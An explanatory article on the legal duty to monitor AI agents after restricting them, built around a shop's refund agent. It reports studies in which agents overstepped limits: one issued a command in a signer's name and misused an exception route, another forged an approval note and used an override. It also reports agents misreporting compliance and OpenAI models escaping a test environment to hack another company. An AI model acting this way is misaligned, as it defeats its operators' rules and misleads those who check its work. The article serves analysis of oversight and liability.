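# What developers and deployers must monitor after restricting an AI agent

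## Restricting an agent and checking that it obeys

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds, buy supplies and write software. They normally forbid an agent to do some things, such as spend above a limit or pass on personal data, and then have to check whether it obeys. Some of the law on that duty already applies to AI. Judges and legislators made much of the rest for human employees, and it applies to software only by analogy.

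Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the other components as instructions in ordinary language, a memory, tools that connect the model to other systems, and usually some controls and a log. The model reads a request, works out a next step, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats the process until it reaches the goal or something stops it. The agent's tools and permissions determine which actions it can take, while its instructions and how often a person steps in determine how freely it chooses among them. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* observes that an agent that may only suggest a reply to a customer poses a different problem from one that may send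 it.

The term "AI agent" has no settled legal meaning. The European Union's AI Act does not define it, but the Act's rules for AI systems and models still cover agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. In older legal and economic usage, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies that thinking to AI and finds the familiar problem of information asymmetry, in which the agent has information about its own conduct that the principal lacks. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, including monitoring, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

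### A shop with a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' requests, looks up their orders and pays money back, but the shop forbids it to pay more than £200 without staff approval. Suppose also that the agent takes 50,000 actions a week, including look-ups and messages as well as payments, and that one action in 10,000 is a breach, meaning an action that a restriction forbids. That makes five breaches a week. If each costs the shop £400 on average, the total is £2,000 a week, or about £104,000 a year.

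The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The AI Act calls it the provider, which *Article 3* (in the European Commission's edition) defines as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. One company may well supply the model and another the refund software built around it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that these can be separate legal entities with different obligations. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. If it had built the agent itself, it would be both developer and deployer.

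The user is whoever deals with the agent directly. Here that is mostly the customer, but also the employee who approves large refunds. An affected third party doesn't deal with the agent but bears the consequences of its actions. One example is an independent seller on the shop's website whose earnings cover a wrongful refund.

### Four kinds of restriction

The easiest way to impose the £200 limit is a written instruction. The shop puts it in the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives before each conversation) or in a policy document that the agent can open. Enforcement then depends on the model following the instruction, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out.

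How often an agent obeys a written rule depends heavily on where the rule appears. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. The agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal document. These rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the surrounding software pressed the agents to keep going until the task was complete. Ignorance of the rule explains few of these violations, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the text of the rule had reached the agent before it first used a work tool.

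One run closely resembles the shop's situation. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It issued a signing command in the name of an authorised signer, which the payment tool rejected, and then stopped and reported that the payment was awaiting a signature. The software twice prompted it to continue. The model noted that an exception route existed for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. This payment was not one of those, but the model used the route anyway. Its final report described the payment as following the documentation. When the user's request included the same rule, the model held back through six such prompts.

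These rates come from situations that researchers designed to make the rule and the task conflict, and they vary widely by model. Under pressure, violations of document rules ranged from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another. The shop's rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't directly comparable, because it counts all 50,000 actions, most of which come nowhere near the limit. If one action in a thousand does, the rule matters 50 times a week, and five breaches are 10% of those occasions, slightly worse than the average for user-stated rules under pressure.

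An instruction also fails when the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply the rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) added an organisation's general rules to the system prompt but withheld the details about particular people and items needed to apply them. Violations fell from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122, which is still about four in ten. The shop's agent could have the same problem. If it cannot see that the shop refunded £150 on an order this morning, it cannot tell that another £150 takes the total past £200. Whether the second payment breaches the rule depends on how the shop worded it. If the rule covers only single payments, splitting a refund is an evasion, meaning that it reaches the forbidden result by a route the rule did not name, whether or not the agent intended it.

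In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to follow rules, or to refuse certain requests, without a reminder. A shop that buys its agent takes no part in this training and cannot easily tell how reliably the agent will follow rules. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the same job, choosing a supplier of printer toner for a company, under an environmental rule that covered purchases above $1,000. Suppliers with the required certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across the same set of conditions, the models' compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and the developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models would comply more often.

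The models responded differently to small changes in wording. Ten of the twelve complied fully with a plain command. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine only $2,400, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 100%. So a model's general tendency to follow rules doesn't establish whether it will follow this particular rule, in these words, with this customer pressing for money. The shop has to measure that on its own agent, and again when the developer replaces the model.

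The model's disposition matters much less when the shop withholds the tool, account or password that the forbidden action requires. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared written instructions with removing tools, using requests written to lure agents into using tools outside their role. Given a written list of permitted tools and a ban on all others, three models, all small or dated by now, still chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of tests. When the software removed those tools from the agent's view, the figure was necessarily zero. The guarantee covers only the removed tools, so it does not prevent misuse of a tool that the agent keeps. Uppala also excludes stolen credentials and cases in which an agent passes work to a second agent with wider permissions.

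The shop's whole difficulty is that the agent has to keep its refund tool. The agent would be useless without it, but an agent that can pay £180 can also pay £380 unless something checks the amount.

A technical barrier is software outside the model that inspects each action and rejects those that fail a test. For example, the payment system could refuse any refund above £200 that has no recorded approval, however persuasive the customer and whatever the model has concluded. IMDA recommends fixed limits like this over prompts, especially for riskier actions, and advises deployers to add monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. The case for barriers is strong because other measures only lower the rate of harmful actions, although *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges that prompts and surrounding software can cut it more than a hundredfold. In the OpenAI and Hugging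 Face incident of 2026, the agents were contained by the boundary their operator could enforce, regardless of the limits it had intended.

A barrier checks only what its designer thought to check, though. One that checks the size of each payment will stop a payment of £350 but allow two of £175. It will also allow £180 for goods that the customer never sent back, or £350 in store credit if the agent issues that with a different tool. A barrier also relies on its inputs being true. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, a regulatory filing lacked the finance chief's signature. The agent, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, added a false note that the finance chief had approved the filing by email and submitted it with an override option, and the regulator's portal accepted it. Many real payment systems have an override for emergencies. If the agent can use it, the barrier works only as long as the agent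 obeys instructions not to.

### Preventing, detecting and proving

All four kinds of restriction are meant to prevent breaches. The shop also needs a person or software to detect any forbidden action that gets through, preferably while there is still time to do something about it. And it must keep records that show what the agent did on a given day and on whose authority, because a customer, an auditor or a court may ask months later.

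Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A payment system that blocks unapproved refunds but keeps no record prevents breaches, but the shop cannot show that it did. A complete log that nobody reads would satisfy a court, yet would let five breaches a week continue for years. The shop's bank statement shows that £350 went out on Tuesday, but not whether a member of staff agreed to it.

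IMDA's framework describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. A tamper-proof ledger records each step, including blocked attempts. This is the company's own account of its system. An overpayment that stays under the caps and the ceiling would still pass every check, and although the ledger would show how it happened, someone would first need a reason to look.

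An agent can complete its task correctly and still break rules along the way, so good results are not a reason to stop monitoring it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined customer-service tests in which agents handled airline bookings and shop orders, including refunds. The original scoring mainly checked whether the task ended in the right state. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that passed, depending on the model and the setting, included a violation of some kind that this scoring had missed. Many of the violations were misstatements to customers rather than forbidden actions, and another AI model did most of the judging, so the figures are not a rate of unauthorised payments. They do show that a correct final balance is weak evidence that the agent obeyed. The agent's own summary is no better as evidence, since in the violations that Lee and colleagues examined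 closely, two of the twelve models falsely reported compliance in more than half of their cases.

The shop also can't wait for complaints. A customer who receives £400 too much has little reason to report it. Customers whose justified claims the agent refused will complain, but *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a joint forum of UK regulators, warns that users may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision to deny a refund. A shop that tightened its rule until no breach was possible could withhold money that consumer law entitles people to.

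*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance on existing law from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is responsible for what its agent does as it is for what an employee does, even if another firm designed the agent. The CMA expects regular checks, and for refunds it wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers. It does not specify how many of 50,000 weekly actions that person should check, or what five breaches a week would indicate about the shop's precautions. What does the shop owe its customers, its regulators and others after it has written the rule?

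## Why a prohibition does not end responsibility

The shop does not escape liability for an unapproved £350 refund merely because it told the agent to stop at £200. English judges settled the equivalent point for human employees in 1862, and lawyers still argue about AI agents largely in terms drawn from such employment cases. Those cases bind employers, but courts and legislators have so far decided little about whether the same rules apply to a company that deploys software.

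### When an employee does what the employer forbade

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the employer took every care. The employee must have committed the wrong in the course of the job (in American terms, within the scope of employment). In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers a card forbidding them to race with or obstruct another omnibus. One driver pulled across the path of a rival company's omnibus and caused an accident. The trial judge directed the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted for its purposes, but not if he had acted for a purpose of his own. The jury found for the plaintiff, and the appeal judges held the company liable despite the card, because the driver was doing the company's business when he blocked a competitor, even though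 the company had forbidden that way of doing it.

One of the judges, Blackburn, illustrated the limit with a footman who takes charge of his master's coach. The footman may believe he is helping, but driving is not part of his job, so the master does not pay for the damage.

English courts have since had to decide in each case whether the employer had restricted how the employee did the job or what the job was. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), a garage hand with no licence drove negligently although his employer had expressly forbidden him to drive. The employer was liable because the ban concerned conduct within the job. In *Twine v Bean's Express Ltd* (1946), a van driver gave a forbidden lift to a man who died when the van hit a bus. The court treated that ban as a limit on the job itself, because carrying a passenger was not part of the driver's work, even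 though he was doing that work at the time. Yet in *Rose v Plenty* (1975), the Court of Appeal held an employer liable to a child whom its milkman had allowed to help on his round against orders.

The line is not sharp. An unapproved refund looks much more like *Limpus* than *Twine*, because the shop's agent is there to pay refunds. If the agent used its email tool to order new stock, that would be closer to the footman's case.

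American courts often start from the Restatements of Agency, summaries of case law that courts may choose to adopt, compiled by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under the second Restatement, from 1958, an act may fall within the scope of employment even though the employer forbade it. *Vicarious Liability*, a set of teaching materials from Open Casebook, reprints a 1979 Wyoming judgment that quotes this rule and the related tests. The conduct must be of the kind that the job involves, happen roughly within the authorised time and place, and serve the employer at least in part. For unauthorised acts, the Restatement lists ten further factors, including whether the employer supplied the instrument that did the harm and whether it had reason to expect the act. Both would count against the shop, because it gave the agent its payment tool and, if it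 has measured five breaches a week, has reason to expect another.

An employer avoids liability mainly by showing that the employee had a purely personal motive. In the Wyoming case the employer won because its carpenter had crashed his own car on the way back from depositing a cheque. Geistfeld (2024) criticises this "motive test" because it almost always defeats claims against employers by victims of sexual assault at work, even where the job created the opportunity. In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, an Arizona case on the legal database vLex, the exception matches the third Restatement of 2006 and applies only if the employee was following an independent course of action that did not further the employer's purposes and lay outside its control. Software has no personal business to pursue, and its operator can normally switch it off, so few breaches would fall outside the scope of employment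 if courts applied this test to AI agents.

A customer who was promised £350 by the agent may not need to prove any wrongdoing to hold the shop to it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can commit its principal to a deal if the principal's own words or conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent had the power to make it. A £200 limit that the shop never mentions to customers gives little protection against such a claim. A 2026 briefing on US law by the law firm Baker McKenzie applies the doctrine to AI agents. It also cites the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped make it. The Act's definition of that term seems broad enough to cover modern AI agents, but the rule applies only where the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound, and courts still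 have to decide when it is.

### Careless supervision and unenforced rules

A negligent supervision claim is based on the organisation's own carelessness. A practice guide on vLex sets out the US version, in which the claimant must prove that an incompetent employee wrongfully caused the injury and that the employer knew or should have known of the incompetence beforehand. An employer that checked properly and found no problem therefore has a good defence, which it would not have against a vicarious liability claim. But the claimant can succeed even if the employee was acting far outside the job.

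The second Restatement defines this kind of carelessness broadly. It covers poor supervision, ambiguous orders, failure to make proper regulations, and the use of improper "persons or instrumentalities" in work that puts others at risk. An Arizona court adopted this wording in 1981, and vLex's *Negligent Hiring, Retention or Supervision* (2011) quotes it. Because it includes "instrumentalities", this rule fits software more easily than anything in vicarious liability does. If the shop's £200 rule is unclear about whether split refunds count towards the limit, drafting it that way could itself be careless. A clear prohibition can also help the claimant, because it is evidence that the shop foresaw the risk.

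In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply claims of negligent selection and negligent supervision to AI agents. A business that chooses an unsuitable agent without reasonable checks risks a claim for negligent selection. If that agent passes parts of the work to other agents, which the business did not choose, the more likely claim is negligent supervision. How much supervision the business owes depends on the task.

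A US wage regulation, 29 CFR 785.13, covers employees who do work that their employer does not want done, for instance by staying on after a shift. Under the regulation, as reprinted in FindLaw's *Duty of management*, "the mere promulgation of a rule against such work is not enough". Managers have the power to enforce the rule, so the regulation requires them to do all they can to enforce it.

That sentence settles only whether the employer owes wages, on the principle that an employer may not accept the benefit of work and refuse to pay for it. It gives no claim to an outsider whom the employee harms, and it does not bind deployers of AI agents, since nobody owes software wages. (US workplace-safety law, which does concern harm, has a four-part defence that also requires more than an announced rule.) Even as an analogy, the wage rule fits some breaches better than others. The shop loses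 money when its agent overpays a customer, so it is not keeping a benefit from the breach. A company whose sales agent wins orders by making forbidden claims about a product is much closer to the employer who welcomes the unpaid overtime, because it gains from the breach.

### An airline's chatbot and a California statute

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

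Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The decision rests on negligence, however, not vicarious liability. A company must take reasonable care that its statements to customers are accurate, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not done so. He had little evidence either way. The airline had supplied no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and Rivers did not discuss testing or monitoring in the decision or identify any precaution that would have been enough. He relied on the wrong answer itself and on the airline's failure to explain why customers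 should trust one part of its website over another. Applied this way, a duty of reasonable care comes close to liability for every wrong answer. The decision also contains no sign that Air Canada had instructed the chatbot not to give this answer, so the case only indirectly supports the idea that a prohibition is no excuse.

The *Moffatt* decision also carries little authority. The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and in this case it worked from written submissions by a claimant without a lawyer and an employee of the airline. Its decisions do not bind courts. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases to follow. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision, but recommends it to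 companies as a reminder that they remain liable for what their AI tools do.

California also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, already binds developers and deployers of AI agents. It was enacted through Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

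The section leaves every other defence open and expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A Californian version of the shop could still argue that a seller's loss had a different cause, that the developer's latest model update was to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of error. A seller who sued for negligence would still have to prove carelessness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, stresses that the bill does not change the basis of liability. TechNet, a technology trade group, had objected that the bill risked creating strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later warned that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB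 316* (2025) records that senators amended the text on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remain. The final wording largely addresses the concern about excluded evidence.

The Senate analysis also states that no defendant is known to have succeeded with the defence that the bill removes. It cites Air Canada as an example of an attempt, relying on a BBC report that attributes the words "separate legal entity" to the airline, although they were Rivers's paraphrase. The practical effect of the statute may therefore be small. A company that can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent would do, often on much the same facts. The shop's test results and logs then become important evidence of what it could have foreseen.

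The Assembly committee asked whether the owners of a "rogue" AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers do about employees. It is unsettled whether the statute bars this argument. A court could treat it as a version of the defence that the statute forbids. It could also hold that the claimant must prove the AI acted within the scope of its duties to establish vicarious liability, in which case the statute would not bar the argument.

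### How far software resembles an employee

The word "agent" makes the comparison look closer than it is. Desai (2026) contrasts its use in computer science with its use in common law, where agency is a relationship between persons that depends on consent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires both the principal and the agent to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Gabison and Xian doubt that current language-model agents can agree to this. Under the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it.

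A more basic difficulty is that vicarious liability transfers a wrong from one person to another. The omnibus driver breached a duty of care he owed to other road users, and his employer answered for that breach. Software owes nobody a duty, so strictly speaking there is no wrong to transfer. It also has no assets for a claimant to pursue, and no employment contract under which the company could discipline or dismiss it. A claimant harmed by an AI agent can pursue only the organisations behind it, whereas a human employee would normally remain personally liable alongside the employer.

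Scholars disagree about whether vicarious liability suits AI agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers talk of it misplaced and would adapt existing product and negligence law. Gabison and Xian think that negligence combined with possible vicarious liability may suit agents better than product liability as they become more autonomous, because their work then resembles a service more than a product. The distinction matters to developers because the manufacturer's level of care is usually irrelevant to a US product liability claim, whereas a claim over a service usually depends on how much care was taken.

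The California committee calls AI systems "tools used by human beings", which can be more lenient on a business than treating them as employees. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness however well it supervised. Someone who uses a tool is usually liable only for using, choosing or maintaining it carelessly. If the refund agent is a tool, the shop cannot claim that the agent was pursuing its own purposes, but a seller may have to prove that the shop did something wrong. The CMA's guidance on consumer law treats an AI agent like an employee, but it does not determine the outcome when an injured third party sues for negligence.

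### Whether liability should depend on fault

Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that someone who chooses to act through an agent, and takes the benefits, should also bear the foreseeable costs of that choice, even if they were careful. The argument is at least as strong for software. The shop decides whether to use an agent, what to connect it to and how many customers it handles. The independent seller whose earnings cover a wrongful refund decides none of this and cannot inspect the agent.

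Suppose that the whole £104,000 a year of wrongful refunds falls on such sellers. Checks costing £30,000 a year would prevent three in five breaches and save £62,400. Preventing the rest would save another £41,600, but the shop would have to pay people £150,000 a year to read every action. Under strict liability, the shop bears the full loss, so it will buy only the first set of checks. It will do the same under a negligence rule if the court expects only precautions that save more than they cost, but the sellers will then bear the remaining £41,600 instead of the shop.

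*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) concentrates on the harms that remain after a company has taken due care. It compares them to a murderous rampage by a Wal-Mart employee. The company should pay if it directed the crime or could easily have prevented it, but often it could not have known the employee's plans, and it cannot practicably control everything its employees do. Similarly, the people who train, deploy and instruct AI agents can take due care and still be unable to predict what the agents will do. Monitoring every decision would cost more than the agents are worth, and Kolt also has doubts about monitoring very fast software. When a company has no worthwhile precautions left to take, the threat of liability cannot make it more careful.

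Arbel and colleagues want the law to put pressure on the AI as well as on the company, just as it does on the employee as well as the employer. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own, with assets that it can lose when it causes harm. The AI systems would then take precautions to protect the resources they need for their goals, provided they respond to such losses much as a rational business would. Compensation would depend on how much money the A-corp holds, because its owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

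The argument about deterrence is right about the number of checks, as the £41,600 shows. But liability serves two other purposes. It compensates the sellers, who were even less able than the shop to prevent the loss. It also affects whether the shop uses the agent, and for how much of its work. Suppose the agent saves £65,000 a year in wages, the checks cost £30,000, and human staff would have made no such errors. Under a negligence rule, the shop gains £35,000 and keeps the agent, while the sellers lose £41,600, so together they are £6,600 worse off. Under strict liability, the shop would have to cover the sellers' loss, which would leave it £6,600 worse off, so it would go back to human staff. If the agent saved £100,000 in wages, the shop would keep it under either rule, but only strict liability would repay the sellers. Herbosch makes the general point that a negligence rule may allow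 too much of a risky activity, even if it secures the right amount of care.

Strict liability also has drawbacks. Herbosch notes that it removes the victim's incentive to take care, which matters if sellers could cheaply spot wrongful refunds in their own accounts. It can also discourage companies from deploying useful agents whose benefits go largely to others, because the deployer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the gain. And it does little when the company has no money, since the company can't compensate victims and has little reason to fear a judgment.

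Few US statutes or judgments yet mention AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie, and neither *Moffatt* nor AB 316 imposes strict liability. A seller who sues the shop for negligence must therefore identify something a careful shop would have done, and the shop will need evidence that it did so.

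## What counts as reasonable steps

To decide whether the shop was careless, a court compares what it did with what a careful organisation would have done in the same circumstances. Courts have hardly begun to work out what that means for AI agents. The closest developed model is in US workplace-safety law, where an employer can avoid a penalty by proving that it took proper steps to stop employees from breaking a safety rule. Employers who use this defence are in a similar position to the shop, because they forbade something that happened anyway. But the model applies to AI agents only by analogy, and even for employers it is a defence to safety citations, not to lawsuits.

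### The employee misconduct defence

To use the defence of unpreventable employee misconduct, an employer must prove that it had a work rule to prevent the violation, communicated the rule adequately to its employees, took all reasonable steps to discover non-compliance, and enforced the rule when it discovered violations. This is harsher on employers than negligence law, where the claimant bears the burden of proof.

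The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the federal body that rules on disputed safety citations, decided *Secretary of Labor v. Cooper/T. Smith Corporation* (2020) on the fourth element. The company repaired ships in Alabama as Blakeley Boatworks. In June 2016, a Blakeley supervisor and a fitter were replacing part of a ladder inside a barge's tank, more than five feet up and without fall protection, when the supervisor fell and was badly injured. Blakeley contested the $4,900 penalty and won before an administrative judge, who believed the company had no earlier disciplinary records because it had had no earlier violations.

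The Commission reversed that ruling. Blakeley had a disciplinary policy, but nothing showed that it had used the policy for a safety violation before the accident. Of the ten disciplinary records it produced from 2016, nine dated from after the accident, and the tenth concerned an employee who had carelessly burned a mat. Blakeley had dealt with other safety infractions at the yard through unrecorded spoken reprimands, although its policy required a note in the personnel file. Spoken reprimands alone suffice only in rare cases, where the employer has a long and nearly spotless record despite frequent opportunities for violations.

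Blakeley's response to the accident weakened its case further. The safety director scolded the fitter but did not record the reprimand, and less than three weeks later the company promoted the fitter to supervisor. Eight months after the fall, it still had not disciplined the injured supervisor because it wanted him to recover first. The Commission found this understandable, but it had excused such delays only for employers with records of past discipline. Blakeley lost because it could not prove that it enforced its rules, and the Commission did not consider whether stricter discipline would have prevented this fall.

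Washington State wrote its own version of the four elements into statute in 1999. The employer's safety programme must include training and equipment as well as rules, and enforcement must be effective "in practice and not just in theory". The Washington Department of Labor and Industries' *Unpreventable Employee Misconduct* (2009) sets out how inspectors should test this. For example, they check whether the employer's own inspections are random and unannounced, and whether their frequency is proportional to the volume of work.

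### Applying the four elements to an agent

The shop already has a written rule, but the rule must cover the violation at issue, and a limit that doesn't mention split refunds may not. The technical barrier is a clear equivalent of the equipment Washington requires. A shop that relied on an instruction when its payment system could have blocked unapproved refunds would struggle to meet even this first element.

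The communication step is harder to apply to agents. An employer trains people and checks that they have understood. An agent receives its rule as text, and delivering the text is weak evidence that the agent will obey. In Lee and colleagues' workplace tests, the agents that broke the rule had nearly always received it. Tests in which the agent obeys the rule when it conflicts with the task would be better evidence. Washington inspectors check that employers train new employees and those whose duties change. By analogy, the shop should repeat its tests when the agent gets a new tool, not only when the developer replaces the model.

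The duty to discover violations applies well to AI agents, and may be stricter for them than for employees. A computer can easily record everything an agent does, whereas no foreman can watch every worker all day, so "all reasonable steps" plausibly includes more monitoring for an agent. A shop that doubled its agent's workload but still checked only 100 conversations a week would fall short of what Washington inspectors look for. Unannounced checks also matter, because some models follow instructions less reliably when the prompt suggests an audit is unlikely. The shop should therefore examine the agent's ordinary work as well as staged tests.

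The analogy is weakest for discipline. A reprimand works because the employee remembers it and wants to avoid another, and because colleagues hear about it. A stern sentence in the system prompt is only one more instruction. The shop can instead narrow the agent's permissions, add a barrier, change the model or withdraw the agent. A dated record of the breach, the correction and a fresh test would serve the purpose of Blakeley's missing personnel notes. If the shop raised the agent's limit to £500 three weeks after a run of unapproved refunds, it would be acting much like the yard that promoted the fitter.

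A deeper problem is that the defence assumes a person departed from a sound system. The shop's agent uses the same model and instructions in every conversation, so a breach in one is evidence about all the others. Five breaches a week look like a defect in the system, or what the Washington directive calls "a continuing compliance problem". An equivalent defence for deployers would help mainly with the first breach of a new kind, because after that the shop knows, or should know, that the agent does this.

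### What the shop should have known

Negligence law holds an organisation responsible only for harm that a reasonable person in its place would have foreseen. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives deployers little protection, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk. They add that deployers ought now to know about published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

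Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. The shop could foresee wrongful refunds from the day it wrote the limit. It might not have foreseen that the agent would issue store credit through a loyalty-card tool because a customer posed as an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by a senior judge, says English law probably favours the broader description. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, does not bind courts. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that developers and deployers are highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will also depend on the supervision they exercised or should have exercised.

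An earlier draft left more room for a defence. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, the draft said that when an AI reaches its objective in an unexpected way, a court may have to consider whether a reasonable programmer would have found that manner of failure difficult to predict. A developer could still argue that a novel failure was difficult to predict, but the argument would be weak for split refunds, which any experienced shop assistant could have predicted.

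Constructive knowledge is the legal term for what an organisation should have known. Washington's safety regulator, for instance, must prove that the employer knew of a violation or could have known of it "with the exercise of reasonable diligence". In Blakeley's case, the parties agreed that the supervisor's knowledge counted as the company's. An agent may have no human supervisor present, only a program that scores each action for risk and stores the result. This raises the question of whether a shop knows about a refund that the program flagged if nobody read the flag.

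Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would treat such logged warnings as evidence of what a reasonable developer with the same system would have foreseen. They compare the developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. The comparison is convincing for specific warnings. But they also suggest that a developer who trains a model on documents describing a risk cannot claim ignorance of it. Large language models are trained on documents about almost every risk anyone has written down. If all of that counted as the developer's knowledge, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. Mukherjee and Chang leave the exact boundary to the courts.

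A California court may soon have to consider what OpenAI should have foreseen. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous "without proper oversight" and in a flawed environment.

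The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Any incidents before July would be strong evidence of foreseeability. After the attack, the company acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the case may not produce a ruling on negligence.

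OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. That may have some merit as a complaint about fairness, but as a defense against a charge of carelessness it would conflict with a rule that US courts have applied since 1932.

### When common practice is careless

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off the New Jersey coast. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they carried no working radio receivers, which could have warned the crews in time. The owners appealed, and in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand noted that only one company supplied radios for its tugs. The others relied on whatever sets their crews happened to bring, and Hand described such a set as partly a toy.

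In the extract that Whitney reprints for an economics course, Hand reasoned that a suitable radio set was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The courts ultimately decide what care requires. Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper*, a database entry, lists judgments that still quoted the rule in 1999 and 2000.

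The shop therefore can't defend itself merely by showing that its competitors don't screen refunds either, though evidence of common practice still matters. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects developers to cite compliance with future industry standards as a defence, provided that the accepted practice withstands "logical scrutiny". According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK taskforce expects English courts to consider industry guidance, expert evidence and how a defendant selected and tested its model, and to revise the standard as practice changes.

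Mukherjee and Chang think that a developer who ignores its own safety logs is in a weaker position than the tug owners, who merely failed to buy radios that would have warned them. This is right where the logs contain a clear warning. But the radios were cheap and reliable, and a monitor that raises a thousand false alarms for each real breach is neither. Under the *Hooper* rule, an industry is at fault for neglecting a precaution that works, so a claimant would need evidence of how well the monitor performs.

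### Whether keeping logs increases liability

A log can be used to prove what the shop knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise the shop to keep as few logs as possible. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company had known about dangers in its fuel system. Similarly, a log of 200 unapproved refunds, with no sign that anyone acted on them, would give a claimant much of the evidence needed against the shop.

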